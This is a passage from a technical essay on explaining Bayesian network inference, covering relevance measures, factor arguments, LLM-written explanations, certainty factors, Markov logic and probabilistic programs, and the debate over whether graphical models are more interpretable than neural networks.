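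The most relevant explanation avoids the padding by allowing combinations of only a few variables. It scores each combination by how many times more probable the evidence is when the combination holds than when it doesn't. In ASIA, 80.8% of people with bronchitis are short of breath, compared with 13.2% of people without it, so bronchitis scores 80.8 / 13.2, or about 6.1. No other combination that Derks and de Waal list scores above 2. The explanation for breathlessness is therefore bronchitis alone, without smoking, which makes bronchitis more likely but adds little once bronchitis is included.

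### Which missing facts could change the conclusion

An explanation can also show whether an unobserved variable could change the conclusion. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (Kwisthout, 2022) starts from the most probable conclusion, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) conclusion. This conclusion is MAP-independent of an unobserved variable if it would stay the same whatever the variable's value.

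With only an abnormal X-ray, ASIA's conclusion about lung cancer is "absent", by a narrow margin. Here is what would happen if the doctor learned one more fact:

| Variable | Probability of lung cancer for each value | Could the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Asia | 37% if yes, 49% if no | No |
| Smoking | 65% if yes, 14% if no | Yes |
| Tuberculosis | 5.5% if present, 53% if absent | Yes |

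Pearl's test of relevance, conditional independence, would count all three variables as relevant because each changes the probability. Kwisthout considers this too strict a test for excluding variables from an explanation, since it keeps some that don't help explain why one conclusion is favored over another. On this view, the doctor should hear about smoking and tuberculosis and can ignore the trip.

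Checking variables one by one can miss combinations that change the conclusion. In one of Kwisthout's examples, the probability of A is at most 44% when only B or only E is observed, whatever its value. If both are observed to be true, the probability rises to 60% and the conclusion changes. Kwisthout therefore distinguishes weak MAP-independence, which covers each variable separately, from strong MAP-independence, which covers every combination. Ten unobserved two-valued variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and testing for MAP-independence is intractable in general.

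Renooij observes in *Surfing the waves of explanation* that this technique concerns the effects of possible future observations, not of observations already made. A doctor can use it to decide which test to order next, but understanding how the existing findings led to the result requires another method.

### Ranking the findings

Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, designed such a method for emergency doctors, who may have little time to read. It measures a finding's impact by removing it and recomputing the answer. The impact is the Hellinger distance between the probabilities with the finding, p₁ to pₙ, and those without it, q₁ to qₙ:

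H = √( ½ × [(√p₁ − √q₁)² + … + (√pₙ − √qₙ)²] )

The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no outcome in common. The program lowers a cut-off step by step until at least half the findings count as significant. It then checks whether each significant finding shifts the answer in the same direction as the evidence as a whole or in the opposite direction.

The explanation has three levels, so a doctor can stop after the first. Kyrimi and colleagues demonstrate them with a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients:

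1. The first level gives the result and the significant findings. One patient has an 11% risk, described as a 14% increase over the average trauma patient. Blood in the chest, a low consciousness score, a high-energy injury and more than 500 ml of fluids before arrival support the increase. A systolic blood pressure of 168, a lactate level of 0.9 and the absence of a long bone fracture count against it.
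2. The second level names unobserved variables that carry the evidence to the target. Here they are the severity of tissue injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues. The probability of a severe injury is 49%, more than three times the average.
3. The third level shows which findings affected each of these variables. For example, blood pressure supports a normal oxygen supply, while blood in the chest counts against it.

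The "14% increase" is relative, which a hurried reader could miss. The average patient's risk is a little under 10%, and this patient's is only slightly higher.

Removing findings one at a time can also hide how they work together. In the ASIA case, the X-ray has an impact of 0.41 and the absence of tuberculosis only 0.03. The X-ray alone makes up half the evidence, so the program would stop there and leave tuberculosis out. Yet ruling out tuberculosis moves the probability of lung cancer from just below 50% to just above it. The program's explanation would therefore suit a doctor who asks which finding matters most, but not one who asks which finding made lung cancer more likely than not.

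### Factor arguments

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that explains the routes evidence takes through a network instead of ranking individual findings. It represents each route as a factor argument, a set of connected steps from one or more observed variables to the target. An algorithm determines which routes to present together, ranks them by strength and turns them into sentences.

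The algorithm first converts the network into a factor graph, in which every probability table becomes a node. It then lists the paths from each finding to the target that visit no node twice. In the ASIA case, one path runs from X-ray through the node "Tuberculosis or cancer" to Lung cancer, and another runs from Tuberculosis through that node's probability table to Lung cancer. A long path from X-ray through Dyspnoea, Bronchitis and Smoking has no effect, because Dyspnoea is an unobserved collider.

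**Calculating each step.** Every table on a path turns beliefs about some variables into a belief about the next one. For a table φ and a next variable X, the step effect is

step effect on X = Σ(φ × incoming beliefs) / Σφ

where both sums run over all the table's variables except X, and the algorithm rescales the result to sum to one. The division removes whatever the table would imply about X without any evidence, leaving only the effect of the evidence.

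An abnormal X-ray has probability 0.98 if the variable Tuberculosis or cancer is true and 0.05 if it is false. The denominator is 1 in both cases, so rescaling gives 0.95 and 0.05. In the next step, tuberculosis is absent, so Tuberculosis or cancer can be true only if lung cancer is present. The effect on Lung cancer is therefore also 0.95 to 0.05, or 19.6 to 1 before rounding.

An argument's strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its effect on the value of interest to its average effect on the other values. When the variable has only two values, this is the change in log-odds, which here is ln 19.6, or about 3.0. A strength of zero means the argument changes nothing, and a negative strength means it counts against the value.

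Some findings support a conclusion independently, while others only make sense in combination. To tell which is which, the algorithm multiplies the effects of the separate arguments and compares the product with the effect of the combined argument. If the two differ by less than a chosen threshold in log-odds, it presents the arguments separately. In the ASIA case, the X-ray path alone has an effect of 1.9 to 1 and the tuberculosis path alone has none, so their product is 1.9 to 1. The combined effect is 19.6 to 1, about ten times larger, which is a log-odds difference of ln(19.6 / 1.9), or about 2.3. Unless the threshold is higher than that, the algorithm gives the doctor one argument containing both findings.

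**Writing the sentences.** Templates turn the steps into text, with "causes" for steps along the arrows and "is evidence that" for steps against them. An adverb expresses the change in log-odds:

| Size of the change in log-odds | Adverb |
|---|---|
| Above 10 | Certainly |
| 1 to 10 | Strongly |
| 0.5 to 1 | Moderately |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Weakly |
| Below 0.1 | Tenuously |

The direct version for this patient gives the two findings, then the inferences drawn from them. The abnormal X-ray makes Tuberculosis or cancer strongly more likely, and this, together with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely. A contrastive version shows the interaction. Tuberculosis or cancer usually means lung cancer, and because tuberculosis is absent, "we can be strongly more certain" of lung cancer.

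A one-sentence overview also gives the two findings and concludes "we infer that <Lung Cancer> = <present>". This is too confident for a probability of 53%. The adverbs don't correct this, because they describe how much a probability has changed and not its final value, so the increase from 5.5% to 53% counts as strong.

A commenter on *A framework to explain Bayesian models*, an Alignment Forum post whose framework also draws on message passing, thought such language could help people in ordinary arguments. For example, two people may argue over whether A or B caused C when either A or B is obviously a cause of the other.

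### The explanation as an approximation

A reader can check the effects by multiplying the target's original odds by each argument's effect and comparing the result with the network's answer. For the patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, the original odds of lung cancer are 0.055 to 0.945. Multiplying them by 19.6 gives a probability of 53.3%, which matches the network's answer exactly.

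The same formula is very inaccurate if the doctor knows only the X-ray result. The effect is then 1.9 to 1, which implies a 10% chance of lung cancer, while the network's answer is 48.9%. The error arises because the formula sums over the unobserved variable Tuberculosis and gives "present" and "absent" equal weight, although only about 1% of patients have the disease. The formula therefore treats tuberculosis as a much better alternative explanation for the X-ray than it is. Sevilla and colleagues describe the step effect as purely heuristic and without clear semantics.

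The algorithm was tested on seven networks from the bnlearn collection, ranging from the five-variable lung cancer network to ALARM, which has 37 variables. Evidence and targets were chosen at random, and the results were compared with those of loopy message passing, a standard inference method that is approximate when a graph contains loops. The mean error in the probabilities was between 0.07 and 0.14, depending on the network. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, so the two methods ordered cases by probability in nearly the same way. On the whole, the algorithm overstated the strength of the arguments.

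The method also slows down quickly as networks grow. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of paths. Even when Sevilla and colleagues limited combinations to at most two paths, they judged the method suitable only for small or medium-sized networks, with around 20 variables and few interlocking loops. Allowing larger combinations took much more time and did not noticeably reduce the error.

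A doctor who reads such an explanation is therefore relying on two models, the network and a simplified account of how it reasons. The high rank correlation suggests that the account usually ranks probabilities correctly, but an average error of 7 to 14 percentage points matters if treatment depends on whether the risk exceeds 50%. If an explanation seems wrong, the doctor can't tell from the text whether the error is in the network's tables or in the explanation. Showing the network's probability beside the text would expose some errors, including the one with the X-ray alone, but not whether the text correctly represents how much each path contributed.

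Other methods simplify in different ways. Kyrimi and colleagues' method uses the network's own probabilities but leaves out findings below the cut-off. Renooij ends an overview of the field by warning that "effective explanations are not always accurate".

### Explanations written by language models

Templates produce stiff text. Hennessy and colleagues note that most templates are in the present tense, which is confusing when the findings date from different times. Templates also can't answer follow-up questions. In 2002, Lacave and Díez found no explanation method for Bayesian networks that attempted a dialogue with the user, but large language models make such a dialogue possible.

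In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (2025), Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues connected ChatGPT-4 to a network of 27 measurements from French breadmaking. Other software did the calculations and the chatbot described the results. It correctly interpreted a test showing that a loaf's colour and thickness were related even after accounting for crispiness, but then commented at length on what this meant for bakers. Its answers were less useful on questions specific to breadmaking, and their quality depended on details such as whether the variables had English or French names. Babakov also used language models to build a network for a case study, then generated explanations of it for real users.

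A language model could in principle also do the calculations. Keppens tested this with GPT-5.4 on four small networks for legal evidence in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (August 2026). The model had to compute and explain a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the suspect is guilty divided by its probability if the suspect is innocent.

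In one network, investigators have already found material from the victim on the suspect, and then find material from the suspect on the victim. The correct ratio for the new finding is about 18, because the earlier finding already suggests contact between the two. In nearly half of 100 runs, GPT-5.4 gave about 390, which would be correct only if the earlier finding were unknown. A typical wrong answer also included a made-up reason why the earlier finding made no difference. The mistake exaggerated the evidence against the suspect more than twentyfold, and a juror could not have detected it from the text.

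When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and ratio and told the model not to recalculate them, all the ratios were correct. When told in a leading question that the suspect was now 18 times more likely to be guilty, the model correctly replied that the evidence was 18 times more probable if the suspect was guilty, which is a different claim. Newer language models may make fewer calculation errors, but exact software can already do the calculation for networks of this size.

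Correct numbers did not always produce a good explanation. In another of the networks, a jury acquits a defendant and then learns of previous convictions. The ratio is 0.66, so the convictions slightly favour innocence. Given only the probabilities, GPT-5.4 mostly restated them. When Keppens added some of the messages that pass between neighbouring variables during inference, the model often gave the actual reason, which is a case of explaining away. The police must have had some reason to charge the defendant. For a guilty person it was probably hard evidence, but for an innocent one a criminal record is a likelier reason. Keppens repeated only the numerical test 100 times, so the study doesn't show how often the model gives a wrong reason for a correct ratio.

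## The case that graphical models join logic and statistics

MYCIN could list the rules behind a diagnosis, but few of those rules were certain. The program dealt with meningitis and blood infections, where a finding usually makes a disease more likely without proving it. MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they first tried to treat the number on each rule as a probability, but gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation and used "certainty factors" instead. Some researchers came to see graphical models as a bridge between logic and statistics mainly because of the trouble certainty factors caused. A graphical model stores knowledge in separate pieces, as a set of rules does, and uses probability theory to combine them.

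### Certainty factors

A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), an encyclopedia article that dates from around 1990, explains why Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan invented certainty factors for MYCIN. Earlier medical programs had assumed that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms are independent of each other given the disease, but both assumptions were often false. Researchers now call a model that makes the second assumption naive Bayes.

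Heckerman illustrates the method with a story about a burglar alarm. Dr Watson, a practical joker, phones Mr Holmes to say that the alarm at Holmes's house is sounding. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, confirms it. Holmes has three rules:

- If Watson reports the alarm, it is sounding (0.5).
- If Gibbons reports the alarm, it is sounding (0.9).
- If the alarm is sounding, there is a burglary (0.99).

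Two positive factors a and b for the same conclusion combine to a + b − ab, so the two calls together give 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Factors along a chain multiply, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

Heckerman proved that one can convert a positive certainty factor into a likelihood ratio λ by setting the factor equal to (λ − 1) / λ. A factor of 0.94 corresponds to a ratio of about 17, meaning that the two calls are about 17 times as probable if there is a burglary as if there isn't. Heckerman's Bayesian network for the same story gives a ratio of 16, so the rules work well here.

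The rules fail when Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm and hears a radio report of one. Two more rules link the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). The newscast then counts as further evidence for the alarm, so chaining the rules raises the factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. The factor should fall, just as high pollution made smoking less likely among the cancer patients. In the Bayesian network, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%, and the newscast lowers it to 0.06%.

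Holmes could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary. But the rule would also apply if nobody had phoned. In that case there would be no alarm to explain, and the newscast should make no difference. To get every case right, Holmes would need a separate rule for each combination of observations. In 1987, Heckerman and Horvitz pointed out in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that the number of such rules can grow exponentially with the number of observations.

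Correlated evidence causes a different error. In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports say that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula combines them into 0.875, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8. It gives the same result if all three reporters relied on the same telephone interview, even though their reports would then provide little more evidence than one report, which has a ratio of 2.

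Heckerman and Horvitz show that a rule may have no single correct factor, even when nothing is hidden. Someone hands you one of three jars at random. The first contains a black and a white jelly bean, the second two white ones and the third two black ones. You draw a bean, put it back and draw again. If the first bean is black, the probability that you have the mixed jar stays at one third. If you draw a black bean after a white one, you certainly have the mixed jar. The rule "if black, then the mixed jar" would therefore need a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

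### Why logical rules don't have this problem

In his 1988 textbook, Pearl distinguished two properties of logical rules. Detachment means that a rule can use a belief regardless of where it came from, and locality means that the rule applies regardless of what else is believed. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, however we learned that they are parallel and whatever else we know. Certainty factors assume both properties, but both fail when either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Hearing about the alarm through phone calls should raise our belief in a burglary, but inferring the alarm from an earthquake should not.

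*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a 1980s paper by Heckerman and Horvitz, argues that uncertain rules are modular in syntax but rarely in meaning. A programmer can add or delete a rule without touching the others, but the right number to attach to it depends on what else is in the system. This weakens the claim that rule-based programs were transparent. A doctor could read and agree with every MYCIN rule, yet reject the conclusion the rules produced together.

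Pearl called such systems "extensional", meaning that they attach a degree of certainty to each statement and calculate the certainty of a combination from its parts. Probability theory is "intensional", because it assigns numbers to possible states of the world, and the probability of any statement is the sum of the numbers for the states where it is true. Extensional systems are easy to compute with but get cases like the earthquake wrong. Intensional systems avoid these errors, but they seem to need a number for every possible state.

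### A graph of local judgements

That apparent need for a huge table was one reason AI researchers resisted probability. According to Darwiche, they also doubted that people reason with numerical beliefs and asked where all the numbers would come from. Factorisation removed the need for the table. In Darwiche's account, Pearl left the other two objections mostly unanswered but showed enough advantages of probability to silence the critics.

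The graph preserves much of what people liked about rules. An expert can add a variable by naming its parents and filling in one table, and the tables can't contradict each other. Heckerman and Horvitz call this a weaker kind of modularity, because it relies on independence assumptions about each variable separately. The expert chooses those assumptions, whereas the formulas for combining certainty factors impose them.

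Bayesian networks also keep the division that John McCarthy proposed for AI in 1959, between a knowledge base specific to a subject and a general procedure for reasoning with it. Variable elimination works on any network, whether it concerns burglaries or blood infections. Ordinary logic is a special case, because a probability table of only zeros and ones is a truth table, like the one for the variable "Tuberculosis or cancer" in the ASIA network.

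Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, tried to repair logic without numbers by labelling each rule as causal or evidential. If the sprinkler was on, a causal rule leads us to expect wet grass. An evidential rule leads from wet grass to rain, but Pearl's system doesn't apply it to a belief that rests only on a causal rule, so it doesn't infer rain from the sprinkler. It does infer rain when the evidence for wet grass is wet shoes.

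The labels were not quite enough, because two explanations can both be causal but differ in strength. Missing spark plugs fully explain why a car won't start, so they should stop us from concluding that the battery is dead. Having an English professor for a father only partly explains why a child can read, so we can still conclude that the child is probably over seven. The system needs some measure of strength to tell these cases apart, though Pearl thought a rough one might do. This is good evidence that graphical models join logic and statistics, since the system began with logic and ended up needing something like probabilities.

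Shortliffe came to a similar conclusion. He and Heckerman state in the abstract of *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

### Rules for every person

Plain Bayesian networks only partly join logic and statistics, because each has a fixed list of variables. The lung cancer network describes one patient, so a clinic can apply it to many patients only by treating them as unrelated. If people tend to smoke when their friends do, the clinic needs a new network for every group of friends. First-order logic can cover all groups with one statement, using expressions such as "for every person x".

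Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced Markov logic in 2006 to combine such statements with probabilities. A modeller writes logical formulas and gives each a weight. A "world" specifies whether every basic statement, such as "Anna smokes", is true or false, and its probability is

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ is the number of its instances that are true in that world, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is a Markov random field, with one factor for each instance of each formula.

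One example is the formula "for every x, if x smokes, then x has cancer", with a weight of 2, applied to a world with only one person, Anna. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.

| Anna smokes | Anna has cancer | Formula | Unnormalised weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.319 |
| Yes | No | False | 1 | 0.043 |
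| No | Yes | True | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.319 |
| No | No | True | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.319 |

If Anna smokes, the probability of cancer is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. A smoker without cancer makes a world less probable but not impossible, so exceptions don't cause contradictions as they do in ordinary logic. At a weight of 0, the formula has no effect and the probability is 0.50. The probability rises to 0.993 at a weight of 5 and 0.99995 at 10. As the weight grows without limit, the formula becomes a strict rule and the calculation becomes logical deduction.

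We can add Bob, who is Anna's friend, and a second formula with a weight of 1: if x and y are friends, then x smokes exactly when y does. If we learn that Anna smokes, the probability that Bob smokes is 81%. For 100 people, the same two formulas define a model with 10,200 variables, made up of 100 for whether each person smokes, 100 for whether each has cancer, and 10,000 for whether each counts each of the 100 people as a friend.

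The weights are not as easy to read as the formulas. In the one-person world, Anna smokes with a probability of only 36%, although no formula mentions how common smoking is. The model makes smoking less likely because only a smoker can break the cancer rule. When Bob is added, the probability falls to 27% for each of them. A modeller can correct this by adding a formula for the base rate of smoking, but its weight would have to change with the number of friends.

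### Programs that make random choices

Probabilistic logic programs keep the general rules but use numbers that are easier to interpret. Taisuke Sato worked out the underlying theory in 1995, and ProbLog is a well-known language of this type. The modeller assigns probabilities to some independent basic facts and writes strict rules for what follows from them. The probability of a statement is the total probability of the combinations of facts from which the rules can prove it.

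Suppose each person has a 30% chance of taking up smoking independently, and each friend has a 20% chance of being influential enough to pass the habit on. A rule states that people smoke if they took it up independently or if an influential friend smokes. The probability that Bob smokes is

1 − 0.70 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.342

or about 34%, compared with 30% if Bob had no friends. The 30% and 20% keep their meanings however many people there are, and a health researcher could compare them with survey data. Anna and Bob can influence each other, which arrows between their two smoking variables could not show without creating a cycle. The program avoids circular reasoning because a proof must start from someone who took up smoking independently.

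Probabilistic programs are more general still. They make random choices and come with a method for working out which choices probably led to the observed results. Because a program can contain loops and conditions, even the number of variables can depend on chance. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, credits probabilistic programming languages with uniting three traditions in AI. They combine symbolic AI's precise, reusable components with neural networks' efficient methods of fitting parameters and probability theory's way of reasoning under uncertainty.

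One of Tenenbaum's examples is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates what happens next with an approximate physics engine, like one in a video game. It needs no training on examples of falling towers. The same simulator can predict whether more red or yellow blocks will fall off a table if someone bumps it. Nobody could draw the model as a small graph with readable tables, but a programmer can still find and change the line that sets the friction.

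### From probabilities back to logic

Researchers have also extracted logical rules from probabilistic models. A classifier with a finite set of possible inputs and a yes-or-no output defines a logical function, even if it calculates probabilities internally. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) use this fact to convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same decision as the classifier for every input.

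A naive Bayes classifier might use three tests to diagnose a disease that half of all patients have. Each test is positive for 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones. The classifier answers "ill" if the probability of illness is at least 50%. A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a negative result divides them by 4.

| Positive tests | Odds of illness | Probability of illness | Decision |
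|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | Ill |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | Ill |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% | Well |
| 0 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | Well |

The classifier is therefore equivalent to the rule "at least two tests are positive". To build the diagram, an algorithm considers the tests in order and merges partial results after which the remaining tests would lead to the same decisions. If the first two tests disagree, the odds are 1 to 1 whichever one is positive, so both cases lead to the same question about the third test. This reduces a full tree with seven questions to a diagram with four. A doctor could memorise the diagram as a rule to accept the answer of the first two tests if they agree and otherwise follow the third.

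The diagram also lets us find minimal sufficient reasons, which Shih and colleagues call prime-implicant explanations. Each is a set of findings that guarantees the decision whatever the other findings are, but no longer does so if we remove any member. If a patient's first two tests are positive and the third is negative, the only such reason is that the first two are positive. A patient with three positive tests has three such reasons, one for each pair of tests. The same-decision probability described earlier is always 100% for a sufficient reason. The approximate factor arguments of Sevilla and colleagues do not guarantee the decision in this way.

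However, the rule treats probabilities of 80% and 98.5% alike, which matters if the treatment is dangerous. It also depends on how common the disease is, like the symptom-to-disease rules that Pearl criticised. If only 5% of patients were ill, the rule for the same tests would become "all three tests are positive".

Sufficient reasons can also be long. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy, and converted it into a diagram with 630 nodes. The classification of one Republican had 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and the shortest listed nine votes. A less demanding kind of explanation consists of yes votes that would be enough to preserve the classification if the member's other yes votes were switched to no. This Republican's classification had five such explanations, each with three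 yes votes. One set was the votes on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador and crime.

Shih and colleagues proved that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. However, the new algorithm in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) solved 492 of 554 test problems within a limit of four hours each, while the previous best method solved 166. On one problem with 22 yes-or-no inputs, the new method took 30 seconds and the old one nearly seven hours. The resulting logical circuit has 2,453 nodes and covers about 4.2 million possible inputs.

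The new algorithm also handles more than two classes. In an example with three types of disease, a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate receives a diagnosis of type 2. The high blood pressure and positive scan are enough for that diagnosis, whatever the heart rate. The algorithm can also find the smallest changes that would alter the diagnosis, and in this example normal blood pressure alone would change it.

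This supports the bridge view less than it may appear to. Zhang and Darwiche note that researchers have applied the same approach to random forests and to neural networks with binary values, so Bayesian networks are not the only models with equivalent logical formulas. The graph does make the formula easier to find, because it shows which groups of inputs are independent given a few variables between them. The algorithm uses this to settle some decisions without trying every combination.

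### Language models that write the programs

Someone still has to write the formulas or the program. Tenenbaum proposes that language models translate between ordinary language and a probabilistic program, and that the program do the reasoning. In an early test, a language model turned descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for the physics simulator. The results, averaged over a few translations and simulations, predicted people's judgements almost as well as the original model did from images.

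A later prototype builds a small model for each question. Told that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and asked how hard Sam tried, it works as follows:

1. It translates the result and the question into code.
2. It writes down relevant assumptions in English, for example that stronger athletes probably tend to put in more effort.
3. It turns these assumptions into a probabilistic program.
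4. It runs inference on the program to answer the question.

The researchers then added facts that other participants had invented, such as a competitor with a stomach virus. The prototype extended its program to include them, and its answers were much closer to people's judgements than those of a language model reasoning in words alone. The test measures how closely the answers resemble human reasoning, not whether they are right. Tenenbaum also cites a January 2025 study in which leading models did poorly at judging whether towers were stable, but newer models may do better. The more lasting advantage for interpretability is that the assumptions are written down. A coach who thinks weaker athletes try harder could find that assumption in the second step, change it and run the program again.

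### Whether the combination keeps the costs of both sides

Critics can argue that joining logic and statistics also joins their disadvantages. Experts have to define the terms and write the rules, as they did for MYCIN, and somebody also has to supply numbers, as in statistics. A general rule about friends turns into thousands of connected variables, and exact inference over them can be too slow to be practical. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic explanation in deep learning by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes early symbolic systems as transparent but brittle and hard to scale. It still lists scalable formal reasoning as an open problem, even though nearly half of the 273 studies it reviewed combine symbolic methods with neural networks.

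Heckerman and Horvitz conceded in 1987 that a Bayesian network needs more probabilities and more computation than a simple set of rules, but argued that rules that represented the same dependencies correctly would usually be at least as demanding, as the earthquake example shows. This is a good answer to a defender of MYCIN, but not to someone who would rather train an opaque learner than use rules at all.

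Tenenbaum replies that nobody needs one big model of the world. A program with only the variables relevant to one question is small enough for fast inference, and a language model can write it with little effort and discard it afterwards. Tenenbaum expects models that used to take weeks to program to take a day or less. But in the areas where such models predict human reasoning best, people still wrote at least part of the code. Small models also make the choice of variables more important. If the language model leaves out the stomach virus, the program will reason correctly from incomplete assumptions, and readers will notice only if they think of the virus themselves.

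## The objection that labels and size decide readability

The program states in English its assumption that stronger athletes try harder, so a coach can dispute it. But the calculation would run just as well if the programmer had named the variables "x17" and "x42". For this reason, Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that graphical models look easier to understand than neural networks mostly because people have given their variables helpful names.

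His example is one of Pearl's networks, in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet and slippery. The argument has four steps:

1. The mathematics never uses the names. The same code could model how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
2. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings therefore leaves the model's content unchanged, although it now looks much harder to understand.
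3. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world. For a neural network, success might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees.
4. The equivalent task for a graphical model is to ignore the names and work out what each variable stands for. We are no better at this than at the same task for a neural network.

Grounding is the correspondence between a variable and what it is supposed to represent. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks here, because their variables have no names that people could mistake for knowledge of what the variables mean.

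Here is the lung cancer network with random strings for names and with 1 and 0 for values:

| Variable | Parents | Probability that the variable is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| qv | none | 0.10 |
| mz | none | 0.30 |
| tk | qv and mz | 0.05 if both are 1; 0.02 if only qv is; 0.03 if only mz is; 0.001 if neither is |
| hb | tk | 0.90 if tk is 1; 0.20 if it is 0 |
| wd | tk | 0.65 if tk is 1; 0.30 if it is 0 |

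If hb is 1, the probability that tk is 1 is still 5.0%, and qv still explains away mz. But a radiologist can no longer object that 0.20 is too high. The same numbers could describe a factory where humid weather and an old machine cause faulty batches. An inspector rejects 90% of faulty batches and 20% of sound ones. Customers complain about 65% of faulty batches and 30% of sound ones.

Wrong names can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose someone swaps the labels "X-ray" and "Dyspnoea". All the calculations would still be valid, but a doctor would read that a positive X-ray raises the probability of cancer to 2.5% and that breathlessness raises it to 5.0%, when the correct figures are the other way round.

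### How much a person can read

Names also help less when there are too many of them, and Muehlhauser's doubts about transparency were partly about size. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, explains why size matters by separating three senses of transparency:

| Sense | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time |
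| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand the training method, for example by proving that it always reaches a single solution |

Lipton mainly compares neural networks with linear models, rule lists and decision trees, but the distinctions also apply to Bayesian networks. A doctor can simulate the lung cancer network, since the calculation for a positive X-ray took six short steps. The MILDEW network is too large for this, because just reading its 540,150 parameters at ten seconds each would take about 188 eight-hour days.

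Lipton doubts that linear models, rules or decision trees are interpretable by nature, because a long list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Following one prediction can be much easier than understanding the whole model. For example, a full decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has over a million end points, but each prediction takes only 20 questions.

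Decomposability is also limited, because a parameter's value can depend on which other variables the model includes. In Lipton's example, a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 30% rate of breathlessness in the lung cancer network's probability table covers everyone without cancer. If a modeller added bronchitis as a second cause, that row would split in two, and neither new figure would have to be 30%.

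Algorithmic transparency depends on the data. With complete records, a program can fill in each table by counting, for example by finding the share of smokers in polluted areas who have cancer. If nobody recorded who had cancer, the program would have to treat cancer as a latent variable. It could then swap the values "present" and "absent", change the tables to match, and fit the records equally well.

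### Following a calculation without knowing what it is about

Readers of the post replied that Wentworth had conflated grounding with following how a model's parts combine to produce an output. Even without meaningful names, an engineer can see that qv affects hb only through tk, but finding out something similar about a neural network takes research.

One commenter developed this reply with a thought experiment in which researchers discover that a neural network is running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayesian network. The commenter argued that this would be great progress even if the researchers had no idea what the variables meant, and that anyone who builds a Bayesian network has this knowledge from the start. Wentworth accepted part of this argument and also agreed that a probabilistic model would be somewhat more interpretable than a neural network for the same system,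 but he considered grounding the main problem for both.

The reply works for learned latent variables as well as hand-built ones, because the inference algorithm is the same. But it is of little help to a doctor, who can know that tk probably equals 1, and exactly why, and still not know whether to operate.

### Five parameters or five thousand

Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that its title is too strong. If a probabilistic program needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter expected that a probabilistic program with the abilities of a very advanced AI would have billions of unlabelled nodes, and suggested the milder claim that such systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

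Size matters less when both models are small. The 10-number Bayesian network and the 49-number neural network for lung cancer are both simulatable, because a patient person could do the arithmetic by hand, but only the Bayesian network is decomposable.

One commenter guessed that even converting a very large neural network into a fully labelled Bayesian network might provide only 1 to 5 of the 1,000 units of understanding we would need before trusting it with critical decisions. Another pointed to big systems that people understand piece by piece, such as game engines and epidemic simulators. But programmers designed and tested those systems in parts, so they are good evidence that people can understand large hand-built models but weak evidence for large learned ones.

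### Names that come from the data

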